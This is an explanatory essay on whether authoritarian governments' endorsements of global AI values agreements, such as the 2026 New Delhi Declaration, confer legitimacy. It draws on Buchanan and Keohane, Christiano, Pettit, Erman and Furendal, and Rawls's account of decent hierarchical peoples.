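# Authoritarian Governments in Global Agreements on AI Values

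## The dilemma and its terms

In February 2026 governments met in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, which followed earlier AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They endorsed a common text, the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that both the United States and China had endorsed it. The final list of endorsers, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations fund for agriculture. The countries include Norway, Canada and Japan, as well as Iran, Myanmar, Cuba, Russia, China and Saudi Arabia.

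The declaration is an AI values agreement, a text in which states say what AI should respect or promote, such as dignity, human rights, fairness or national sovereignty. Many of the governments behind such texts are authoritarian, meaning their people cannot remove them through free and fair elections. How unfree their states are, and in what way, varies widely. It is unclear whose agreement these governments give when they sign, but if they stay out, it is unclear in what sense the text is global.

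### Two arguments

The inclusion argument is a case for having every government at the table.

1. A norm for everyone needs everyone's agreement.
2. Only governments can give that agreement for their populations.
3. So a norm for everyone needs the agreement of every government, authoritarian ones included.

Premise 1 rests on a democratic idea. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the political theorists Erman and Furendal (2025) reason that because AI affects everyone, its development should arguably be under democratic control. Joris de Mooij makes a more practical argument in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026), which discusses the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. De Mooij holds that the UN has one advantage over smaller clubs such as the G7, because it brings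 all countries together on formally equal terms. De Mooij also acknowledges that a forum open to all has trouble agreeing on more than the lowest common denominator.

The best support for premise 2 comes from the philosopher Thomas Christiano. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), he argues that states are still by far the most effective systems for making power accountable to people, and that they can represent their members to the wider world. He concludes that international law should work through the consent of states until something better exists. But Christiano trusts states to represent people because many of them have developed democratic accountability. That reason does not apply where voters cannot remove the government, so the premise needs a weaker justification there, such as the fact that no one else can ensure the country's compliance.

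Against this stands the legitimacy argument.

1. An agreement binds a people only if someone entitled to speak for that people gives it.
2. Some governments are not entitled to speak for the people they rule.
3. So the signatures of those governments add nothing to the agreement's hold on those people.

In the moral sense used here, a commitment "binds" the people of a country if they have any reason to regard it as theirs, whatever its standing in law.

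The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane gave a well-known version of this argument in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They reject the view that a global institution is legitimate if, and only if, states created it by their consent. Many states, they argue, are undemocratic and systematically violate their own citizens' rights. Such a state's consent cannot pass on legitimacy because there is "no legitimacy to transfer". A defender of state consent can instead argue that requiring every state's agreement protects weak countries from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that this rule also gives tyrannies a veto, and that weak states, which are the majority in multilateral bodies, generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside those bodies than inside them. Christiano defends state consent but would not grant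 an absolute veto either. He argues that a state loses its immunity from the obligation if it refuses an arrangement in bad faith or to free ride on others' efforts.

The legitimacy argument alone does not justify keeping authoritarian governments out, since their signatures could add nothing to an agreement without taking anything away from it. Excluding them requires a further premise, for instance that they weaken the text or gain a standing they have not earned. Buchanan and Keohane also do not think the consent of democracies would be enough to make an institution legitimate. A poor democracy that cannot afford to stay out of the World Trade Organization hardly joins voluntarily. Democratic governments answer only to their own citizens, and since democracies tend to be richer, a rule that counted only their consent might work against the world's worst-off people. Buchanan and Keohane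 defend the presumption that an institution is probably illegitimate if rights-respecting democracies do not continue to consent to it.

Together, the premises of the two arguments lead to a worse result than either argument reaches alone. If a norm for everyone needs everyone's agreement, only governments can give that agreement, and some governments are not entitled to give it, then there can be no norm for everyone as long as such governments exist. Anyone who wants global AI values has to give up or soften at least one of these three claims.

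### What governments put their names to

How much a signature matters depends on the document. Summit declarations are among the least binding. Canada's Department of Justice defines a declaration as a generally non-binding instrument that sets out principles and may have political or moral force. States endorse declarations rather than sign them in the legal sense, though journalists and diplomats say "sign", and this does little harm.

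The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, took up texts of this kind in 2026. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the provisional definition from the Commission's drafting committee: a written agreement that does not, as such, create rights or obligations or have other binding effects under international law. A statement in the text that it does not bind the participants is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter. Without one, their intention has to be inferred from the text and its circumstances as a whole. The drafters in New Delhi called the initiatives in the declaration "voluntary and non-binding" and included no such clause about the declaration itself, but their use of verbs like "take note of" and "recognize" left little doubt that it was non-binding too. Such a text can still have legal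 uses. Some members of the committee pointed out that a non-binding agreement may count as later practice in interpreting a treaty.

A resolution of the UN General Assembly has much the same force and a wider membership behind it. All 193 member states can vote and none has a veto. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* explains that resolutions are only recommendations, except on a few matters such as the UN budget, elections to UN councils and the admission of new members. The Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) nonetheless credits them with political and moral clout, which it attributes to the Assembly's universal membership. This is the inclusion argument applied to an existing institution. The Assembly has already passed one such resolution on the safe use of AI.

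A treaty binds the states that consent to it. After negotiators adopt a text, a state may sign it, but in many cases the state is bound only once it ratifies the treaty, which means formally confirming its consent. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, for example, is meant to keep the use of AI systems in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The European Union signed it on 5 September 2024 and ratified it on 15 May 2026. Iceland, Israel and Georgia signed on the same day as the EU, but the Dutch government's Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no ratification by them. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the total number of signatures to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

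The contrast between the treaty's twenty-one signatories and the ninety countries that endorsed the New Delhi text is only one comparison, and a treaty from a European organisation built around democracy was never going to attract every government. Still, the difference is what one would expect, since governments more readily endorse texts that impose no obligations on them. This matters because Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, conclude that global AI governance needs robust law to be effective and legitimate. If they are right, the texts with the most endorsers are at best a preliminary step.

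### Legitimacy and state consent

"Legitimacy" has two meanings, and much confusion comes from switching between them. Normative legitimacy is the right to make a decision for others, whether or not they recognize that right. A fairly elected government may have the right to sign an AI agreement for its citizens even when most of them despise the government. Sociological legitimacy is acceptance as rightful by the people affected, whether or not that acceptance is deserved. A king has it if his subjects accept his rule as rightful, even if his grandfather seized the throne.

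According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber traced this acceptance to three sources: long tradition, faith in a leader, and trust in legal rules. Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which uses the sociological notion, argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis. The troubling case for values agreements is the reverse, in which a population living under censorship may accept an agreement that its government had no right to sign.

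The legitimacy argument is entirely normative, so a survey in which most people say they trust their rulers would not refute it, though it might still be relevant. The political theorist David Beetham held that power is legitimate when it is justifiable in terms of people's own beliefs. On that view, people's beliefs are part of the evidence, but their approval alone does not determine whether a government is legitimate.

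Legitimacy is also a lower bar than justice. Buchanan and Keohane warn that if only just institutions had the right to rule, people who disagree about justice could never jointly support any institution, and progress towards justice needs institutions. To claim that some governments are not entitled to speak for their people is therefore to claim that they fall below this lower bar, not just that they are unjust, which one could say of any government. Philosophers have never agreed on where the bar is. John Locke held that individuals start with authority over themselves and transfer it by consent to a government, which forfeits it by overstepping natural law. The idea that a government may have nothing to transfer belongs to this view. Thomas Hobbes held that a ruler whom people promise to obey under threat is as legitimate as one they set up by covenant, so long as the ruler protects them.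 Many authoritarian governments meet Hobbes's standard, so under it the second premise of the legitimacy argument applies only to the few that prey on their own people or cannot keep them safe.

State consent is a recognised government's agreement to a text, which international law treats as the state's own agreement. Under Article 7 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers represent their state by virtue of their office, and the article contains no test of how they came to hold it. A foreign minister appointed by a junta therefore commits the country just as one who answers to a parliament does. This is sensible, because otherwise every treaty would depend on each party's opinion of the other's constitution. But the rule covers only when a state is bound, and leaves open whether its people have agreed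 to anything.

### Two senses of "universal"

The inclusion argument begins with a norm "for everyone", which can mean two things. Universality of participation means that all or nearly all states helped negotiate a text or signed it. If all 193 UN members voted for a resolution on AI, participation would be complete, even if half of them did so as a favour to a trading partner. Universal validity is the claim that a norm is justified to everyone, whoever wrote or signed it. Mahatma Gandhi made such a claim for non-violence when he argued that people everywhere had good reason to value it, even though not everyone lived by it.

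In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) argues that a universal value does not need universal consent, using Gandhi as an example. Sen says that if it did, there might be no universal values at all, because someone has objected to every one of them, even motherhood. To call a value universal is to claim that people anywhere may have reason to see it as valuable, perhaps after considering it properly for the first time.

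If Sen is right, the opening premise of the inclusion argument is false when "a norm for everyone" means a norm valid for everyone, though it may still be true of a norm that everyone is expected to help keep. Sen's view is difficult for states to apply, because any bloc can announce that others would accept its values on reflection. The obvious way to check that claim is to put it to people with other histories and interests and see whether it survives their scrutiny. Wide participation is therefore useful as evidence of validity, even if it is not part of what validity means. The quality of that evidence depends on who considers the claim. Sen stresses that people form their values through open discussion, and a government that forbids such discussion at home has not put the question to its people before it signs.

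### Why values differ from technical standards

Some international agreements don't raise these worries. Buchanan and Keohane give the rule of the road as a contrasting example. Once a country has settled which side to drive on, nearly everyone has a selfish reason to comply. Nobody asks whether the people who chose the side had a right to rule, because all that matters is that everyone does the same. Some agreements on AI come close to this. If governments agreed on a common format for labelling machine-made images, Saudi Arabia's signature would be useful because Saudi firms would then use the format, and it would hardly matter whether the ministry that signed spoke for the Saudi people. Christiano observes that with rules of this sort, a better rule that only some adopt can be worse than a poorer one that all follow, which is a strong reason to include everyone.

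A text on values states either what people value or what they ought to value. When the endorsers in New Delhi write of "our shared aspirations", the phrase is accurate only if people do share those aspirations, and Cubans are best placed to say whether they do. A claim about what people ought to value needs reasons, which signing the text does not provide.

Values and standards overlap. A standard for testing whether a hiring system is fair has to adopt some idea of fairness, and a government can hide many political choices in an annex. Furendal's *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* raises the question of legitimacy for technical standard-setting bodies as well. But when the text is openly about dignity or rights, no one can dismiss that question by citing the convenience of a common rule.

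### Four answers

People who want AI values that can claim to be global have four possible responses, and each concedes something at a different point in the two arguments.

- **Include all governments.** A recognised government's agreement is enough, or is worth having for some other reason, whatever its title to speak for its people.
- **Include some.** Certain governments that nobody elected are nonetheless entitled to speak for their people, as the philosopher John Rawls held of what he called decent hierarchical peoples, and the others stay outside.
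- **Exclude authoritarian governments.** Democracies write the norms among themselves, and any claim to universality rests on validity instead of participation.
- **Go around governments.** Someone other than the state asks people directly what they want AI to respect, so that agreement no longer has to pass through their rulers.

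## When a government speaks for its people

The legitimacy argument depends on the claim that some governments are not entitled to speak for the people they rule. To "speak for" a people can mean at least four things, and two invented cases show that a government can speak for its people in one sense but not in another.

In one country, a military council has ruled since a coup and has never held an election. It signs an AI values agreement that gives anyone refused a job, a loan or a state benefit by an AI system the right to have a person review the decision. Most people there would favour this right if asked. In another country, a fairly elected cabinet signs the same agreement. Most voters there oppose it because they expect the reviews to delay their pensions.

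### Four senses of "speaking for"

Legal recognition makes a government the agent of its state. The traditional test is effective control, which means that whoever runs the country acts for it. William Howard Taft, the US chief justice, applied this test in 1923 as arbitrator between Britain and Costa Rica. Federico Tinoco had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fallen two years later, and the next government annulled deals that British companies had made under him. Taft held that Tinoco's regime had been the government of Costa Rica because it had controlled the country, even though it came to power unconstitutionally and Britain had never recognised it. The council and the cabinet have equal standing under this test.

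Authorisation means that the people chose the government, directly or indirectly. Erman and Furendal's *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* gives an example of each from the European Union: citizens elect the European Parliament, while their national governments appoint the members of the European Commission. The cabinet has authorisation, which the council lacks, but its authorisation for this particular text is weak. Its voters were probably thinking about taxes and hospitals, and few of them will have heard of the agreement. Buchanan and Keohane warn that as power passes from citizens to officials, the popular will can come to have only nominal influence, and international institutions lengthen this chain of delegation.

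Accountability means that the people can remove the government. Buchanan and Keohane divide it into standards of conduct, information about whether officials meet them, and the power to penalise officials who don't. If pensions do arrive late, voters can vote the cabinet out and its successor can drop the text. The council's subjects lack that power and probably the information too, since no newspaper would dare to report how many reviews took place. Accountability usually goes with authorisation, but a president who wins a fair election and then abolishes elections is authorised without being accountable. It also matters whom a government answers to. The council may be highly accountable to its generals, much as the World Bank, in Buchanan and Keohane's example, has traditionally been accountable to its biggest donors.

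Interest-tracking means that the government pursues what is good for its people. If human review is good for people, the council seems to have done well here. The cabinet does too if its voters are wrong about the delays, since what people want can differ from what is good for them. But a single signature that benefits people is poor evidence of tracking. Suppose the council signed because a foreign lender made this a condition of a loan, and would have signed the opposite text for the same money. A government tracks its people's interests only if it would have acted differently had those interests been different, and outsiders cannot tell that from a signature.

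The council has legal recognition and may track its people's interests, while the cabinet has recognition, authorisation and accountability but has signed a text its voters dislike. A theory by the philosopher Philip Pettit explains why one might say that the cabinet speaks for its people and the council does not, even though the council's people are the ones who agree with the text.

### Pettit's condition

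Pettit works in the republican tradition of political philosophy, which defines freedom as not being under anyone's domination. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* sorts theories of state legitimacy by whether they appeal to the state's benefits, to its merits or to the will behind it. He prefers the last kind, which requires that the state's will not dominate its members, and argues that only their control over the state can ensure this. On this view, the council dominates its people even when it signs a text they like, because they depend on its goodwill for the text and for everything else. The cabinet's voters have lost an argument, but they can still vote the cabinet out.

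Pettit also applies this condition to relations between states. In *The Domination of States*, the philosopher Gädeke (2016) interprets him as saying that a state represents its people if they control it effectively through elections, contestation and other means of holding it to account. Representative states can claim in their own right that other states must not dominate them. Oppressive states and states too weak to provide basic services have no such claim. Pettit thinks it would be "madness" to make the external freedom of such states an ideal, since it could license murder inside their borders.

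Pettit later made some room for states that are not democratic but are effective and do not oppress anyone. Gädeke reports that he distinguishes responsive representation, in which the people control the government and make it act as they wish, from indicative representation, in which the government's attitudes match the people's but the people do not control it. A non-democratic state can have the indicative kind. This brings Pettit close to Rawls's position on decent hierarchical peoples. It also weakens the requirement of control, because the government's attitudes can stop matching the people's without anyone being able to restore the match.

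### Whether undemocratic consent transfers legitimacy

With these distinctions, the legitimacy argument can take a more exact form.

1. Consent makes a text legitimate for a people only by passing on authority that the consenting government already has.
2. A government has that authority only if it meets a minimum standard, such as respecting basic rights and answering to its citizens.
3. Many recognised governments do not meet the standard.
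4. So the consent of those governments passes nothing on.

Few people would dispute the third premise once they had accepted a standard. The wording of the second matters more, and Buchanan and Keohane's leaves some doubt. They say that states have no legitimacy to pass on if they are undemocratic and also systematically violate human rights. Taken strictly, this leaves out an unelected government that treats its people tolerably well. Later in the same article, though, they write of states that are undemocratic "or lack other qualities necessary for state legitimacy", which implies that democracy is one of those qualities. Pettit's original condition is stricter on this point than his softened one. Anyone who uses the argument against a particular government has to say which version they mean.

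The first premise resembles the rule that nobody can sell what they do not own. In *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, Álvarez finds a similar view in the work of Thomas Christiano, where authority starts from the claims of individuals and state consent then passes it on to international organisations. Where the council rules, nothing connects individuals with the state that consents, so the state has no such authority to pass on.

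However, a signature is also a promise, and people with no right to rule can make promises. Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, stresses that consent creates duties that hold because of their source, whatever their content. Someone who has promised to come to lunch ought to come, even though they had no duty to before. A state that joins a treaty takes on duties of this sort to all the other parties. If the council promises other governments that it will provide human review, the generals owe those governments human review. The transfer argument shows at most that a bricklayer in the capital has no reason to regard the promise as hers, and the council still has its own duty to keep it.

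### Legitimacy from sources other than consent

The first premise also covers only legitimacy that comes from consent, and an institution might be legitimate for another reason. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* examines the possibility that following an institution's directives can help people act on the reasons they already have more successfully than relying on their own judgement would. A health ministry with no laboratory might protect patients better by following an international body's tests of medical AI than by guessing. The ministry would then have a reason to follow the tests no matter who had voted to create the body.

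Buchanan and Keohane's Complex Standard relies heavily on reasons of this kind. Besides the continuing consent of rights-respecting democracies, it has three substantive criteria. The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. It must also roughly follow its own procedures and pursue its stated goals. The more fully an institution meets these criteria, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, though none is a strict necessary condition. Buchanan and Keohane set less demanding tests for such bodies than philosophers often set for states, because the bodies generally do not use force. Buchanan took this point further in a later chapter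 on the legitimacy of international law.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these criteria. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add that it must publish usable information, justify its more controversial decisions and let outsiders challenge its goals, including whom it answers to. If it refuses, they can treat the refusal as evidence that it does not meet the criteria. Independent organisations have to do much of this checking, but they probably could not work openly in the council's country. The evidence would be worse because it would have to come from exiles and foreigners.

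An international AI body could pass this test with the council as a member. The council's consent would add nothing to the body's legitimacy, and its membership would count against the body only if it made the body behave worse. This can happen, as it did with the UN Commission on Human Rights, which Buchanan and Keohane mention. The commission had lost its credibility by 2006 because its members included notorious human rights abusers, and Libya had held the chair in 2003. The test suits a body that makes rules and sets consequences for breaking them. A summit declaration does neither, so the Complex Standard applies more to any institutions governments build to carry out such declarations than to the declarations themselves.

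### Sovereign equality

The UN Charter is based on the sovereign equality of member states, so each has the same legal standing whatever its size, wealth or constitution. Even people who think some governments don't deserve respect can defend this principle. They can point out that if standing depended on how well a government represents its people, someone would have to judge that, and the judges would probably be powerful states with interests of their own. If a poor country refused to let a foreign company train AI models on its hospital records, for example, those states might scrutinise its last election more closely in response.

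Buchanan and Keohane consider a version of this defence, in which treating all states as moral agents worthy of respect is a useful fiction that stops strong states from exploiting weak ones. They reply that nobody who takes human rights seriously can consistently accept the fiction. But people can support a rule that protects all states without believing that all states deserve respect. Courts appoint lawyers even for guilty defendants, because having to establish guilt first would be worse for the innocent. Their objection to giving tyrannies a veto is stronger, but it does not apply to equal standing without a veto, which states already have in the General Assembly.

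Gädeke gives sovereign equality a deeper justification, starting from Pettit's own concern with domination. She argues that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, even if the state does not represent them, because the people keep a basic power to constitute their political order. Suppose foreign governments could dictate the council's policy on AI. If the people overthrew the council, they would inherit a state that took orders from abroad. Gädeke also denies that outsiders can make up for this by improving the lives of individuals, because domination is a continuing relation of power, which kind acts by the dominating party do not end. She concludes that the international order should recognise every state as a member, without ignoring domination inside states.

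*The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) agrees with part of this, arguing for a world in which no state dominates its own people and no outside agency dominates any people. Pettit and Gädeke disagree about whether protecting the people requires protecting the standing of a state that oppresses them. Gädeke makes a good case that it does. But her argument supports giving the council a seat, not the right to say what its people value. She could accept the whole transfer argument and still want the council included.

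Another, more practical argument for the seat is that a people is worse off with no representative than with a bad one. Even a brutal council may want what its people want from the rest of the world, such as cheap access to AI systems or models that work in the national language. If nobody from the country takes part, other governments may overlook these needs. But the council and its people may want opposite things on police surveillance, and there a bad representative can be worse than none, because other governments may mistake the council's position for the people's. The argument therefore supports listening to the council about some clauses and distrusting it about others.

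### Christiano's qualified defence of state consent

Christiano gives states a central place in making international law but asks much more of them than existing law does. He sets out four changes to the traditional doctrine of state consent.

- States that consent must be highly representative of their people, which in its full form means that they are reasonably democratic.
- Experts may make some of the rules, so long as they pursue the aims that the states have set.
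- Negotiations must be fair and treat the parties as equals, which rules out pressure from greater wealth or military power as well as force and fraud.
- States may not refuse to cooperate on morally urgent aims without an adequate explanation.

The political philosopher Martí sums up the result as a fair democratic association of states. This does not support the council's right to speak for its people, because the council fails the first condition.

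Christiano offers a reason to prefer agreement among states to majority votes. If each state had one vote, a citizen of a tiny country would have far more influence than a citizen of a huge one. If China and Vietnam instead settled their treaties by a majority of their combined populations, each person would have an equal say, but Vietnam's political system would be subject to China's. Requiring each state's consent lets each society work out how a new commitment fits its own laws.

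His limits on refusal apply to elected and unelected governments alike. The aims he has in mind are international security, protection from serious and widespread human rights violations, the avoidance of environmental catastrophe, the relief of severe poverty and a decent system of trade. AI is not on the list, though an agreement to stop governments from using it for mass persecution would fall under human rights. The council could refuse to join if it gave reasons that people could reasonably disagree about, such as that a different safeguard would work better. If it refused in bad faith, it would still have the obligation, and other states could press it to join. So the council can come to have duties in this area without consenting to them, and its signature matters less than either side of the debate tends to assume.

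In *Law Beyond the State*, the international lawyer Besson argues that consent matters for democratic reasons, though she agrees with critics that it neither makes international law valid nor grounds its legitimacy. For consent to have this democratic importance, she requires basic political equality, and the consent must be free, fair and informed. The cabinet's consent would fail these conditions too if it signed because a large trading partner had threatened its exports.

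### A democratic minimum for AI

Erman and Furendal (2024) apply a democratic standard to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*. They assume that AI governance is global and that political legitimacy requires at least a "democratic minimum". They distinguish the governance of AI, in which people make rules for the technology, from governance by AI, in which AI systems take over decisions. They conclude that much existing governance of AI lacks properties required for legitimacy, and that handing certain decisions to AI systems would worsen the problem.

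Erman and Furendal object to judging AI governance only by its results, such as less bias or more growth, because this reduces governance to carrying out an agenda and ignores who set it. They consider an arrangement democratic to the extent that the people it affects have a direct or indirect say on equal terms. The people whom AI affects should therefore decide together what its governance is for. Erman and Furendal argue that technology companies may bring useful expertise but represent only themselves, because nobody has authorised them to decide on behalf of others. The same reasoning applies to the military council, because its people have not authorised it either.

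The 2024 article assumes the democratic minimum and doesn't try to prove it, so someone who thinks good results are enough for legitimacy can reject it. In their 2025 essay, Erman and Furendal say that who should have a say, and over what, depends on why we value democracy. A council that reliably served its people could in principle come close to meeting the standard if we value democracy for its results, but not if we value it because it treats people as equals, since the people would still have no say.

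The minimum also doesn't settle which governments should attend a summit. In 2026 Erman and Furendal called for inclusive structures through which the people affected by AI can influence its regulation. The council's subjects are among those people, and they gain no say whether the council attends or stays away. Consulting them directly might help, as might an independent organisation with a mandate to act for them. Erman and Furendal cite the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose mandate to monitor humanitarian law comes from the Geneva Conventions, as a case of indirect authorisation. But every state is party to those conventions, including dictatorships, so part of the mandate came from governments that nobody had authorised. A strict reading of their test would disqualify that part, though few people would want the Red Cross to stop visiting prisoners for that reason.

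### Whether values need more than tariffs and borders

Unelected governments regularly settle tariffs and borders, and other countries generally accept the results. They accept border agreements mainly because someone has to settle borders, and Christiano warns that rival standards for drawing them could lead to war. Tariffs affect interests that outsiders can largely observe. An economist can use prices, wages and exports to assess whether a trade agreement has helped the people of an authoritarian country, without considering whether they elected their government.

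People's values are harder to observe than their interests. A government can learn that its people need cheaper medicine without holding an election, but it will have more trouble learning what they think about privacy or dignity if they are afraid to answer frankly. Outsiders will have at least as much trouble. Interest-tracking is therefore a weaker substitute for authorisation and accountability when the subject is values. Erman and Furendal's view that the people affected should choose the goals of AI governance supports this conclusion, since a text on values is largely a statement of goals.

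However, a values declaration usually places little burden on people, while a badly drawn border can leave a million of them in the wrong country. Buchanan and Keohane connect the need for legitimacy with making rules that impose burdens, as does Christiano. If more burdensome agreements need more authorisation, a non-binding declaration needs less than almost anything else a government signs.

Both views are right about different parts of a text. A sentence that says what a people values needs evidence from that people, even if the text places few burdens on them. A commitment needs more authorisation from them the more it imposes on them. When the council promises human review of AI decisions, it mainly limits its own power, and the generals hardly need a mandate to do that. If the same text obliged citizens to accept AI monitoring of their private messages for the sake of social harmony,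 it would burden people who never had a say, and the council's signature would give them no reason to accept it.

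## Rawls's decent hierarchical peoples

John Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that democracies should accept some societies with unelected governments as equals. He called them decent hierarchical peoples. The government of such a society must consult every part of its population, listen to objections and answer them. The society must also respect human rights and live in peace with others.

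Rawls writes about the foreign policy of a liberal democracy. He asks how far it should tolerate societies that are not liberal, and does not tell other societies how to govern themselves.

### Peoples and states

Rawls writes about "peoples" rather than states because international law traditionally let states go to war for their own advantage and do as they liked with the population inside their borders, and he rejects both powers. The members of a liberal people control their government and feel enough sympathy for one another to want to live under it together. A liberal people offers other peoples fair terms and keeps to them even when it could profit from breaking them, as long as the others do the same. It wants other peoples to respect it as an equal and is ready to respect them in return.

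Real democracies can fall short of this ideal. A society that goes to war for wealth, natural resources or power no longer honours the Law of Peoples and becomes what Rawls calls an outlaw state. He admits that so-called liberal societies sometimes do this.

### The original position

To find fair terms between peoples, Rawls reuses the "original position", a thought experiment from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), his book about justice within one society. In it, representatives choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides whom they represent. A representative who does not know whether she is acting for a Catholic or an atheist has no reason to favour either.

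In the international version, each representative acts for a liberal people. She knows that it is a liberal democracy, but not how large, rich or powerful it is. Rawls argues that the representatives would settle on eight principles, most of them familiar from international law. Peoples are to respect one another's independence, keep treaties, deal with each other as equals, stay out of each other's affairs, fight only in self-defence, observe limits in how they fight, honour human rights, and help societies whose circumstances prevent decent institutions. The representatives would not agree to maximise the world's total welfare, because no people would accept a loss just so that others could gain more.

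Rawls then repeats the experiment with representatives of decent peoples. He argues that they would adopt the same eight principles, since decent peoples do not attack others, want to keep their independence, care about the good of their members and value trade. He does not use the original position to work out how a decent people should govern itself, because the parties to it must be equals and a decent hierarchical people does not regard its members as equal citizens.

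### Five types of society

Rawls sorts societies into five types. Liberal and decent peoples are "well-ordered", and together they make up the Society of Peoples.

| Type | What defines it | How well-ordered peoples should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal people | A reasonably just constitutional democracy | As an equal member |
| Decent people | Not liberal, but peaceful, respects human rights and gives its members a substantial political role | As an equal member |
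| Benevolent absolutism | Peaceful and respects human rights, but gives its members no meaningful political role | Not as a member, though it may defend itself |
| Burdened society | Lacks the political traditions, skills or resources to become well-ordered | Not yet as a member, but they owe it help |
| Outlaw state | Goes to war for its own advantage, or violates human rights | With pressure, and in grave cases with force |

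For Rawls, a state that persecutes a minority at home is an outlaw even if it does not threaten its neighbours. He also allows that there may be decent peoples that are not hierarchical, but does not describe any.

### What makes a people decent

The first of the two criteria for decency is that a society has no aggressive aims and pursues its ends through diplomacy and trade. If it wants to spread its religion or influence, it respects other societies' independence and their people's liberties.

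The second criterion is about the society's own institutions and has three parts. The law must secure human rights for everyone. Rawls's list of these is short:

- life, including subsistence and security
- liberty, meaning freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, with enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought
- personal property
- formal equality, meaning that similar cases receive similar treatment

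The law must also impose real moral duties on everyone in the territory, which people can see as part of a shared idea of justice and not just as orders backed by force. Finally, judges and other officials must believe, sincerely and not unreasonably, that the law follows a "common good idea of justice", which takes everyone's fundamental interests into account. They show this belief by being willing to defend the law in public.

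A decent hierarchical people must also have what Rawls calls a decent consultation hierarchy. People take part in politics as members of groups, such as associations or estates, and each group has a body that represents it. Rawls takes the rationale from Hegel, who feared that people who vote as isolated individuals think mostly of their private economic concerns. Members can dissent at some point in the process, and the government must then reply conscientiously and may not dismiss them as too ignorant to understand. If the reply does not satisfy them, they can explain why and object again, and the government must give a fuller answer. Rawls contrasts this with consultations that rulers hold to extract a pledge of loyalty or gauge the strength of the opposition.

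These conditions allow considerable inequality. The state may give one religion privileges, but it may not persecute the others, and it must help people who want to emigrate. Where a group such as women has long been oppressed, Rawls suggests drawing most of the group's representatives from those whose rights the society violated.

### Kazanistan

Rawls invented a country called Kazanistan to show that a decent hierarchical people is at least conceivable. It is an idealised Muslim society that does not separate religion from the state. Only Muslims can hold the highest political and judicial offices, but people of other faiths can practise their religion without fear, keep most civic rights and rise to senior command in the army. The country's theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual and moral duty, and its rulers have not sought an empire.

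If the rulers wanted to change what schools teach, Rawls's guidelines would require them to consult every group, and everyone belongs to one. The body that represents the country's Christians, for example, must include some Christians who share the group's fundamental interests. The rulers make the final decision, but they must weigh what each body said, and officials must justify the result if asked. The decision should fit the country's special priorities, which include being a decent Muslim people that respects its religious minorities. Representatives can then object in an assembly, where the government must answer them. Rawls imagines that dissent has already brought important reforms for women, after judges agreed that the existing rules did not fit the country's idea of justice.

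Rawls describes no way for Kazanistan's people to vote their rulers out, so it is an authoritarian state. He accepts that it is not perfectly just. He does not assume that any such people exists, though he mentions the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Christians and Jews as something of a precedent.

### The argument for equal standing

Rawls's case for accepting Kazanistan as an equal has roughly this form.

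1. Liberal peoples should give equal standing to a society that deals fairly with other societies and whose institutions meet a minimum standard of justice.
2. A decent people deals fairly with other societies, because it would accept the same eight principles as liberal peoples and keep to them out of conviction.
3. A decent people's institutions meet the minimum, because they secure human rights and give every group a hearing.
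4. So liberal peoples should give a decent people equal standing.

Equal standing protects a decent people from sanctions and also makes it a full participant. Both sides owe each other reasons for what they do. Rawls even thinks that liberal governments should not pay a decent people to become more liberal, although private citizens may raise money for this and anyone may criticise.

Rawls adds that refusing this respect would wound people's pride in their society, cause resentment and perhaps stifle reform. He thinks a decent people is more likely to see the advantages of liberal institutions if liberals respect it. This is a prediction about how real governments behave, and an imagined country is weak evidence for it.

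### Tolerating peoples and tolerating persons

Liberal democracies tolerate religions and philosophies that are not liberal, and Rawls extends this toleration to whole societies. Tan (1998), in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, objects that the extension overlooks important differences between the two cases. A strict church in a liberal democracy cannot take away its members' votes, because the constitution protects their right to vote, but the members of a decent people have no liberal constitution to protect them from a strict government.

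Rawls considers a related objection, that a society which does not treat its members equally cannot claim equal treatment for itself. He replies that a government may rightly consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals, though only the Catholic Church is hierarchical. But a Catholic who dislikes the hierarchy can leave the church without leaving the country, while a Kazanistani who dislikes the consultation system has to find another country that will take her.

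The political theorist Maffettone, who defends Rawls in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, points to Thomas Porter's answer to Tan. In Porter's view, toleration at home and abroad rests on the same duty. Liberals owe a justification to anyone willing to comply with just principles for the right reasons, including people who are not liberals. This explains why liberals owe Kazanistan a justification, but not why a justification that its rulers accept should also satisfy the people they rule.

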